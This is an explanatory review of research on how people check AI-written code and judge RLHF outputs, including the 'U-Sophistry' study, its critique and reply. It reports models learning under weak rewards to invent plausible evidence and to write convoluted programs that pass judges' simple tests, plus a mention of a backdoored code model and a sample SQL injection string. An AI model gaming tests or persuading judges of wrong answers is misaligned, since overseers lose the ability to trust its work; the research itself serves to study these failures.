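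Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who viewed it favourably, but raised more false alarms. If a company recruits mainly people who are enthusiastic about AI, they may err towards accepting the machine's suggestions. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it did not test whether people would have done better without them.

### Whether tests can replace raters

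For code, developers can often use automatic tests instead of raters' opinions. Tests are easy to repeat, and comments or a confident explanation don't affect the result. These are strong reasons to replace raters with tests wherever the correct result is known.

How much a passed test proves depends on the inputs. Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it will meet in real use. Its chance of passing $n$ tests chosen at random from those inputs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A program that passes 100 such tests therefore probably fails on fewer than 3% of real inputs. But this reasoning does not hold if training rewarded the policy for passing the same 100 tests, because the policy may have learned to pass them without solving the general problem.

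The tests also don't check for some faults. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds a customer's orders and lists the newest first. The program builds a database query by pasting the customer's name between two quotation marks. It passes tests for two customers, Ana and Ben, but has four problems.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Why the tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Untested input | The name O'Brien causes an error because its apostrophe ends the quotation too early | Neither test name has an apostrophe |
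| Security | Someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name gets every customer's orders | The tests use only honest input |
| Maintainability | The program repeats the query in five places, so programmers must make each change five times | The tests check results, not how the code is organised |
| Wrong specification | The user wanted to leave out cancelled orders but forgot to mention it | The tests follow the same incomplete request |

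More tests would catch failures on unusual inputs, and would catch security holes once somebody thinks of the attack. Raters may not do better, since they often miss both too. They can help more with maintainability, because an experienced programmer can see when a future change will be difficult. But experts disagreed in Mokhova and colleagues' study, which suggests that developers would still need to decide what kind of code they want.

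A wrong specification is the hardest error for tests to catch, but running the program can help people notice what they left out of their request. On BigCodeArena, most users who continued a conversation asked for more features. Some were new ideas, but others may have been features they had wanted from the start.

Tests and votes also rank models differently. Zhuo and colleagues compared BigCodeArena's ranking with two others using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 with the ranking from users' votes on coding questions at Chatbot Arena, an older site that lacks this way of running code, and 0.43 with the ranking from BigCodeBench, which grades Python programs by running tests. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to BigCodeBench covering only Python. Both figures are imprecise because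 they are based on so few models, and neither measures which ranking better reflects correctness.

Developers can run tests first and ask raters to compare only the programs that pass. The raters' taste then does less harm, because they no longer see programs with obvious failures. But any remaining bugs are ones the tests missed, and raters may miss them too if they check quickly. Wen and colleagues found that a trained model could write incorrect programs that passed the simple tests raters tried.

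Raters may therefore be more useful for improving tests than for voting. When a rater notices that the name O'Brien causes an error, voting against the program affects only one preference label, but adding the name to the tests means every later program has to handle it correctly to earn the reward.

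## Developers checking the work of coding agents

Software developers who use coding agents judge code they didn't write, just as RLHF raters do, but nobody trained a model on their verdicts in the studies below. A rater usually compares two programs and moves on, while a developer usually has one program, can question the agent or repair the code, and may have to maintain the result. These studies are good evidence of how often people find bugs in code that looks finished and why they miss them, but not of which of two programs people prefer.

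### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI agent. In each task the agent wrote one function, such as one that calculates what a member owes. The researchers decided in advance whether the code would be correct, fail visibly or contain a silent defect, a bug that causes no visible failure and passes the available checks. Participants saw one of each kind in each of two three-task rounds, in an order that varied between participants.

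Before participants could finish a task, the code had to pass a set of hidden automatic checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Most rated their Python skills as intermediate.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures. Of the 71 silent-defect cases with usable records, they repaired the defect in 28 (39%).

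### Where the checking stopped

From the participants' messages, test runs and edits, the researchers worked out how far each of the 71 cases got.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
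| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Repaired the defect without a targeted check | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the task required, so few of the failures came from doing nothing. In 40 cases they checked a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of these cases and repaired it in 26.

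Of the 43 failures, 34 happened before the participant had any evidence of the defect. The hardest part was deciding what to test. Once the evidence was on the screen, participants usually understood it and fixed the code.

An RLHF rater only has to recognise a bug, not repair it. Participants recognised the bug in 32 cases (45%), including two in which they repaired it without a targeted check. That is well above the 23% detection rate that raters needed in the earlier calculation to choose the correct program half the time, when those who missed the bug chose correctly 35% of the time.

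But the repair rate varied widely between bugs. Participants repaired one bug in 9 of 12 cases and another in only 1 of 12. The harder one was in a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged a class that ended at 10:00 with one that started at 10:00. If raters found this bug one time in twelve, the correct program would win only about 40% of comparisons under the same assumptions. A reward model that could recognise this kind of bug would then learn to favour code that contains it.

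### Why rerunning the example proves nothing

The defect participants repaired most often was in a billing function. The function should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version also ignored refunds. The invented amounts below show what different tests would reveal.

| Entries for one member | Faulty program's total | Correct total |
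|---|---|---|
| Charge of £50 | £50 | £50 |
| Charge of £50, cancelled charge of £20 | £50 | £50 |
| Charge of £50, refund of £20 | £50 | £30 |
| Charge of £50, refund of £50 | £50 | £0 |

Suppose the supplied example contains a charge and a cancelled charge but no refund. The faulty program and a correct one both return £50, so the result can't tell them apart. If a participant thinks there is a 30% chance that the refund logic is wrong, then after a pass the chance is

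$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 1} = 0.3$$

It would still be 30% after a hundred reruns. A single test with a £50 refund would show whether the program is faulty, because the faulty version returns £50 and the correct one returns zero.

A participant who writes a new test with a cancelled charge works harder and considers the rules of the task, but learns nothing about how the program handles refunds. Asking the agent to "check the code" has a similar weakness, because the request doesn't say what might be wrong. One participant found a defect in another task after noticing that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case. The requirements said that case should not matter, so the participant tried mixed-case input, and the program failed.

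### Confidence, experience and a second attempt

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. If raters behave the same way, a company that kept only their most confident labels would also keep most of the mistaken approvals.

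Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they repaired. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks with each other, since people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others.

People also spent longer on the tasks where they recognised the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they didn't. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped everyone. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably showed who was checking well. Participants who repaired the defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't,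 perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Developers with more programming experience repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants repaired 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. One participant had expected to pass all three, and after failing one, he or she suspected a trap and checked more carefully. Practice may also have helped. RLHF raters seldom get this kind of feedback, because usually nobody knows which bugs they missed.

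### Trust after repeated success

The warning effect of a visible failure may fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants repaired it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one correct task in between, they repaired it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It fits what regular AI users said in the researchers' earlier interviews. One said they checked at first, but "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

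Checking less can be sensible if the agent is reliable, but developers judge its reliability from the faults they notice. Suppose 20% of an agent's changes contain a silent defect and a developer finds 40% of these defects. The developer sees a fault in 8% of the changes and may conclude that the other 92% are sound, when only 80% of all changes are. If the developer then checks less and finds only 20% of the defects, the agent will appear 96% reliable without having improved.

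Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for growing trust in coding agents across seven months of reviews on public software projects. They followed 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of these pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on the code also fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79 as they gained experience. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had probably not become more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the effect of experience remained after accounting for the size of each change.

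Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habit, since reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is not conclusive, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to comment on, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of their code.

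*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that public projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual share for human-written changes. Both findings could be true, because more changes may get a review while reviewers become easier to satisfy. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such trends can reverse under different reasonable choices in the analysis, such as whether to count the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer.

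### A company that doubled its output

If people check agents' code less carefully, more bugs should reach the finished software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, looked for signs of this at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the goal was set, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

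Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of them that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered about 84% by the end, up from 19%.

This does not seem to have let many more bugs through. More bugs should have led developers to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues estimate that AI use increased each developer's reversals 1.4-fold and total pull requests 1.8-fold.

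The researchers also checked how often developers submitted a bug fix to the same part of the company's code within seven days of one of their own changes. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after their other changes. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, which bugs in the earlier changes would not explain. Developers seem to have been busier at those times. He and colleagues estimated the difference between the two effects directly and found it was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

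Written human review fell by almost half, but the share of reversals did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that quality collapses once people stop reading code carefully. Automated reviewers may have found the bugs that people no longer looked for, or the comments people stopped writing may never have caught many bugs.

A smaller decline is harder to rule out. The p-value for the 0.3-point difference was 0.78, which implies a margin of error of about two points, so there could be as many as two extra fixes for every hundred AI-written changes. The comparison would also miss any harm that less thorough review did equally to AI-written and other changes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether these fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

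Counting reversals and quick fixes also misses silent defects until somebody notices them. The billing bug from the experiment would produce wrong bills without an error message, perhaps for months before a customer complained. Even when somebody notices a bug, the follow-up measure leaves out fixes by a different developer and fixes after more than 14 days, the longest period the researchers tested. Code that works but is hard to change might never appear in either measure.

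### Pressure and shortcuts

Reviewers often say that their work has become more hurried. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Forty-one percent felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. The researchers also asked developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding whether various problems had become more or less common.

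| Problem | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

More than half also said review left them more mentally drained than before. One of 24 other developers interviewed described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have damaged the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after accepting the change.

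The survey measures developers' impressions, and only about 9% of those invited took part. Reviewers can report subtle bugs only if they noticed them, so the survey cannot show how many they missed. Automated review did not seem to solve the problem of volume. Developers who used AI for reviewing had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, though they may have used it because they had more to review. Most of the AI users still thought it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews.

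Developers deal with the load partly by taking shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 regular users of coding agents. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 were colleagues of the researchers at Microsoft. The developers put a lot of effort into steering agents beforehand by setting limits, agreeing on a plan and dividing the work into small tasks, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many skimmed the code, or assumed that the agent had followed the plan and that passing tests meant the code was correct.

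The developers also tended to trust the agent where they knew least. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". A rater who knows nothing about a field is in the same position, except that this developer could run the program and see that it worked.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Several developers acknowledged that relying on tests works only if the tests are good, and one still read and approved every line of serious work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, relying on tests was the wrong choice whenever the agent's code had a silent defect, because the researchers had chosen defects that the tests would not catch. Developers at work do not know how often their tests miss such defects. Another shortcut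 was to give the same task to two agents and trust the result more if they agreed, although both can make the same mistake.

### How fast people can read code

Researchers measured the effects of hurried review long before coding agents existed. Many companies used formal inspections, in which people read code at a planned pace and recorded the errors they found. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects results from several studies, including a 1991 comparison of three reading speeds. Multiplying the error rates in the 1991 study by the reading speeds gives the errors found per hour.

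| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Reading five times as fast reduced the errors found per line by 78%, but barely changed the number found per hour. An employer who counted errors found per hour would see no harm in the faster pace, even though far more bugs remained in each program.

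These differences don't prove that speed was the cause. People may read simple code faster and find fewer errors because it has fewer, and stopping to record an error also slows a reader down. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) partly addressed this problem by accounting for programmers' ability and other factors in two data sets covering 617 programs, and reading speed still made a difference. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half of the defects.

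At 200 lines an hour, comparing two 40-line programs takes 24 minutes, longer than the 15 minutes that some of Google's contract raters described. The three seconds a line assumed earlier for those raters is 1,200 lines an hour, faster than any speed in the table.

At the company that doubled its output, each developer changed an average of 5,246 lines a month before the order and 12,505 by April 2026. At the same pace of 200 lines an hour, a colleague reading every changed line would have needed 26 hours a month to review each developer's work before the order and 63 hours by then. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, at a different company, the typical developer spent six to ten hours a week on reviews, or roughly 26 to 43 hours a month. The 63-hour estimate is probably too high, because some changed lines are deletions or are in automatically generated files, which need little reading.

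## Timed judges and a model trained to win their approval

The developers in those studies judged finished code, and their verdicts did not change the agent that had written it. Wen and colleagues studied what happens when such verdicts shape a model's training. They trained small language models to win approval, then gave people limited time to judge outputs from before and after the training. People approved more of the later outputs, although hardly any more of them were correct. The researchers call this "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", because nobody had told the models to mislead anyone.

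Wen and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. A year later, ICLR published a critique by three researchers who had rerun part of the training and found that the model often could not see the text it had to answer questions about. Their findings weaken the results on reading much more than those on programming.

### The tasks and the judges

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two of each question's four answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which answer was correct. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only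 if it passed all of them.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading answers and 20 for the programs, and after a trial round they dropped those who agreed with the model blindly, worked carelessly or submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's. The remaining judges then assessed both models' outputs on 250 questions from each collection. They did not know which model had written an output, and no judge saw the same question twice.

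Judges on the reading task had access to the passage but only three minutes per answer. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Most judges could therefore have read about a fifth of it, or searched it for the parts the argument mentioned. Judges on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs.

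Unlike Google's contract raters, who could lose money by being careful, these judges earned more for being right. A correct verdict on a reading answer paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Programming judges also stated their confidence. At full confidence, a correct verdict paid $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75%, a correct verdict paid $4 and a wrong one $2. Answering "unsure" paid $2. A judge who thought a program was as likely to be right as wrong could therefore expect $5 for claiming full confidence, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. The main results depend only on which side the judge took, and the payments gave judges good reason to choose the side they believed in.

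### Three training rewards

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, against two reward models in separate runs. The "task-specific" reward model learned from 8,525 examples of people judging arguments about QuALITY questions, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a 2024 study of debate. The "general" reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for one of two answers to their own requests.

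No collection of human judgements was large enough for the programming task, so the researchers built a simulated rater. They first watched their judges check programs. The judges relied heavily on running simple tests, writing an average of 2.4 for each program and avoiding complicated inputs such as large numbers or long strings. The simulated rater therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in APPS for that problem, and 0 if it failed either. The researchers measured a test's simplicity by counting how many of the untrained model's programs passed it.

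This reward can favour the worse of two programs. Suppose a problem has 34 tests. One program passes the two simplest but fails 24 of the others. A second fails one of the two simplest but passes the other 33. The first program gets the full reward and the second gets none. Neither is correct, but the second may need only a small repair. The reward does not train a policy to make that repair in a way that generalises, as long as its programs pass the two simplest tests.

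The simulated rater resembled the real ones fairly well. Its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with those of the human judges, whose verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. True correctness correlated at only 0.49 with the human verdicts, so two simple tests predicted approval better than the full set did. The programming reward used no human labels, so this part of the experiment tested training against a simplified rater. The researchers had also modelled the reward on the habits of the people who would later judge the results, and raters who check programs differently might be harder to satisfy.

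### More approval without more correct answers

The table shows how the human judges' verdicts changed.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate (wrong outputs approved) | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

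Even before any reinforcement learning, the judges were wrong about the reading answers over 40% of the time. With only two options, guessing would have made them wrong half the time. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than guessing.

The first two rows also show which outputs gained approval. Approving a wrong output adds an error and approving a correct one removes an error, so if the share of correct outputs did not change, the number of extra wrong approvals is half the sum of the changes in approval and error. For programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so judges approved about 14 more wrong programs for every 100 judged and almost the same number of correct ones as before. With the task-specific reading reward, they approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer correct ones. These figures are approximate because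 correctness did change slightly.

Judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model as the untrained one, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. Reading judges used the full three minutes with both models. Programming judges spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the untrained model's, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model. The error rate rose for most judges, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten students in programming. With so few students, the programming result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

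Both averages are close to the ten-minute limit, so many programming judges probably ran out of time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limits, and more time might have helped the judges equally with both models. Hurried judges became less accurate after the model was trained, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of that drop was due to time pressure.

In a further run, the researchers replaced the flawed rewards with true correctness, so a program had to pass every test in APPS to earn a reward. They had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than before. Programming judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. This comparison is useful because both runs used reinforcement learning but rewarded different things.

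### A program that passed every test its judge wrote

The printed examples show how a wrong program can win approval. In one problem, a text editor takes a line of text in which underscores separate the words and some words are in parentheses. The program has to print the length of the longest word outside the parentheses, followed by the number of words inside them.

The trained model's program passed all four tests its judge wrote, and the judge was completely confident it was correct, but the program passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. Tracing the program by hand on invented inputs shows how reasonable tests could miss the faults.

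| Text | Program's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| `hello_(world)_bye` | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| `good_(day)_sir` | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| `good_(day)_everyone` | 4 and 1 | 8 and 1 |
| `hi_(there_you)_all` | 5 and 1 | 3 and 2 |

The program records a word's length only when it reaches an underscore, so it ignores the last word of a line that doesn't end with an underscore. This doesn't affect the result for the first two lines, because each has a longer word earlier. The program also treats "there" in the last line as a word outside the parentheses, because an underscore follows it. A judge who always puts one word in parentheses and ends with a short word could write any number of tests without finding either fault.

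On this problem the trained model did somewhat better than the untrained model, whose program failed the judge's first test and every test in APPS. On another problem it did worse, passing only 32.6% of the APPS tests compared with the untrained model's 58.1%. But the untrained model's program was clear enough that judges could see, without running it, that it missed a case. The trained model's program had such tangled conditions that its judge resorted to running three tests, all of which it passed.

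Wen and colleagues found the same tendency in the wrong programs generally. After training, these programs had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that each do one job. They also had fewer of the errors that judges looked for first, such as code that might read past the end of a list. In the selected examples, the trained model's wrong programs often passed three to five tests that the model had never seen in training, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

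Training changed the arguments about reading passages in a similar way. Both models invented evidence, but judges sometimes found the untrained model's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical. The untrained model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model stuck to its choice and supported it with plausible statistics or quotations. One judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

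The researchers also tried to identify the wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code after a trigger. On the model trained with simple tests, the probe was not much better than guessing. One possible reason is that the sabotaged model had learned to distinguish good code from bad, while training that rewarded passing easy tests never required the other model to distinguish a correct program from one that merely passes them.

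### How much selection alone could explain

Some of the rise in false positives could come from selection for hidden errors, as in the earlier example of 100 programs. But easy questions dropping out of the comparison can't explain the rise, because Wen and colleagues counted false positives only on questions that both models got wrong.

In the reading task, each question has only one wrong option, so when both models are wrong, they have chosen the same answer and differ only in their arguments. Under the task-specific reward, judges accepted these wrong answers 41.0% of the time with the old arguments and 65.1% of the time with the new ones, so the new arguments were more persuasive, whatever was wrong with the training.

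Programs are different because two wrong programs for the same problem can have different bugs. Suppose that, both before and after training, judges approve 60% of wrong programs that pass simple tests and 10% of those that fail them. If training raises the share of wrong programs that pass simple tests from 39% to 76%, the false positive rate rises from about 30% to 48%. These figures are invented, but they reproduce almost exactly the rise that the experiment found, without either kind of program becoming more convincing. Such a large increase in the share that pass is plausible because the training rewarded programs for passing simple tests.

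Selection could therefore account for most or all of the increase seen in programming. A user who relies on the judge's approval gets more broken programs either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If training has mainly replaced visible bugs with hidden ones, better tests should help a good deal. If it has also made the code harder to read, people who review code by reading it will need help too. The more complicated branching suggests some of both, and breaking down the approved programs by the tests they passed would help separate the two effects.

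The size of the increase is also uncertain. The sample contained 200 questions, split evenly between those both models got right and those both got wrong, so the false positive rates in programming are based on about 100 problems. If one judge assessed each program, the margin of error on the 18-point rise is about 13 points.

Selection can even raise reward scores when the outputs don't improve. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted half of the preference labels and used the resulting reward model to choose the best of several outputs. The chosen outputs were no better than randomly picked ones, although their reward scores kept rising as selection became stricter. If the corruption reversed the labels, the earlier formula predicts this lack of improvement, because flipping half of the labels removes all information about which output is better. The scores still rise because the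 highest of many meaningless scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so developers who watched only the reward would think the outputs were steadily improving.

### Stories the model could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who criticize the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had admired it and originally meant to build on it. They reran the reading task with the general reward model, and at first the result held up. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, which is the usual sign of reward hacking.

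Then they noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They had not known that the starting model the original researchers released already chose B 88.5% of the time. If the correct answers are evenly divided between A and B, a model that always gives the same letter is right half the time, regardless of the passage.

Chandna and colleagues traced the likely cause to the training code, which kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. Its answer was no in about 86% to 88% of cases. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full story.

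The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. A reward model can't tell from these whether a quotation is genuine or the chosen answer is right. It can learn what correct arguments tend to sound like, which the policy can then imitate. When the policy can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, inventing convincing evidence is one of the few ways left to earn a higher reward.

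The critics would consider both problems major bugs in a commercial training system, and they argue that both would exaggerate the effect the experiment was meant to measure. An appendix to the original paper lists the models' inputs, and the passage is not among them. But according to Chandna and colleagues, the paper never mentions that the code shortened the stories or that the reward models worked without them.

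The policy may have had more room to improve than this suggests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, their reading model became more accurate, perhaps by using the minority of shortened stories that still contained the answer or by picking up clues in the wording of the options. The missing text made accuracy hard to improve, but the flawed reward also did little to encourage improvement.

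### Training with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model. Many of the stories are longer than the 4,096 tokens Llama 2 can process, so they used Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, as the policy instead. They had it write its reasoning before its answer, whereas the original policy had answered first and then justified the answer. They also gave the reward model new instructions and marked quotations to show whether they appeared word for word in the story.

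| Training setup | Story available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup, rerun | First 482 tokens for the policy, none for the reward model | Fell slightly |
| New model and instructions | Full story for both | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| New model and instructions | Shortened and missing, as in the original | Stayed near 50% |

With all the changes in place, accuracy and reward rose together. The critics also give a second pair of accuracy figures, 36% at the start of the training run and 70% at the end. Guessing would score about 50%, so the starting figure probably counts unfinished or wrongly formatted answers as errors. Part of this larger gain would then come from learning the format. A final accuracy of 70% or more is still far above chance, and the policy had also stopped favouring one letter.

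The third row of the table shows what happened when the critics shortened the stories again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stopped improving, as expected, but it didn't fall while the reward rose, as it had in the original setup. The missing text therefore can't be the whole reason for that fall, even though the critics write at one point that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information. The new model or the new instructions were enough to prevent the fall, but the critics didn't test the two separately.

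The critics also define reward hacking narrowly, as rising reward with falling accuracy. Wen and colleagues had instead reported that human approval rose while correctness barely changed. A policy whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed near 50% would fit that finding but not the critics' definition. The third setup might have produced such a policy, but nobody showed its arguments to human judges.

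Comparing the second and third rows is more informative, because the model and instructions are the same and only access to the story differs. With the story, training with an ordinary reward model taught the policy to answer correctly much more often. This is strong evidence that the original result depends on withholding information from the models, and that the same kind of reward can encourage honest work when it is possible.

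The rerun covered only one of the two reading rewards. Chandna and colleagues see no reason why the task-specific reward would avoid the same problems, since its reward model was trained on examples that left out the story. Each run with the longer stories took eight powerful processors about three days, and the university researchers had the resources for only one run at a time. They also did not repeat the human study. They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, but a policy with 72% accuracy could still produce very convincing arguments for the 28% of its answers that are wrong.

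For programming, the critics inspected the code and data without training a new model. The training code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which truncated roughly 30% of them by one of the critics' counts and 35% by another. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, a few dozen lines. The critics suggested that the limit on program length encouraged the policy to write dense code, since a program that ran out of space would fail the tests. They also suggested that missing instructions encouraged it to cover more cases than necessary. Either could make programs harder for people to read. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

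### The original researchers' reply

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, because the experiment was meant to show what happens when supervision is poor. A reward model that can't see the story represents a person who has no time to read it. The team noted that earlier research on debate had also withheld the text from judges. It still considers the result unintended because it did not instruct the model to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or reward deception directly.

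The team also defended the shortened stories as realistic, because popular reinforcement learning software shortens long inputs. The leading laboratories can probably afford to train on full texts, but many other companies can't. The team added that studying how such details affect people is useful in itself. They conceded that there is no sharp line between intended and unintended behaviour.

The argument about limited supervision is reasonable when applied to the reward model. Real raters do judge claims they can't check, and the theory of partly informed raters described earlier predicts that this will reward outputs that look good. But a reward model that can't see the story at all is an extreme case. The human judges in the experiment had three minutes and could at least search for a quotation. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier debate research had other help, such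 as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

The reply is weaker on why the policy wasn't shown the story, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide it from the model being trained. The usual worry about RLHF on hard tasks is that a model may know more than its raters and learn that a convincing answer earns as much reward as a true one. In the reading experiment, the policy usually couldn't know the true answer either, so the experiment provides little evidence of how it would have chosen between the two. The policy became more accurate when the critics gave it the story.

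Calling the experiment a deliberately constructed example also narrows the paper's original claim. Wen and colleagues had presented it as a study of "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted it with work that used brittle rewards designed to be exploited. Readers would not have guessed that the policy was answering questions about stories it mostly hadn't seen.

### What survives for reading and for code

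The reading experiment still shows that training can make wrong answers more persuasive to people who are in a hurry. The judges were real people, and they made real mistakes more often about the very same wrong answers. But during training the policy had little chance of being right, and the reward model had no way to detect when it was. The results are therefore not good evidence that RLHF has this effect when both the policy and the reward model have the relevant text, and the one rerun suggests otherwise. The reported figures are not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

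In another experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are technically true. It reports that after RLHF more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while all four kinds became much more common in a marketplace scenario. This gives some support to the general concern by showing that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. The experiment didn't measure how often evaluators mistook a false answer for a true one, and the effect may again depend on what they could check.

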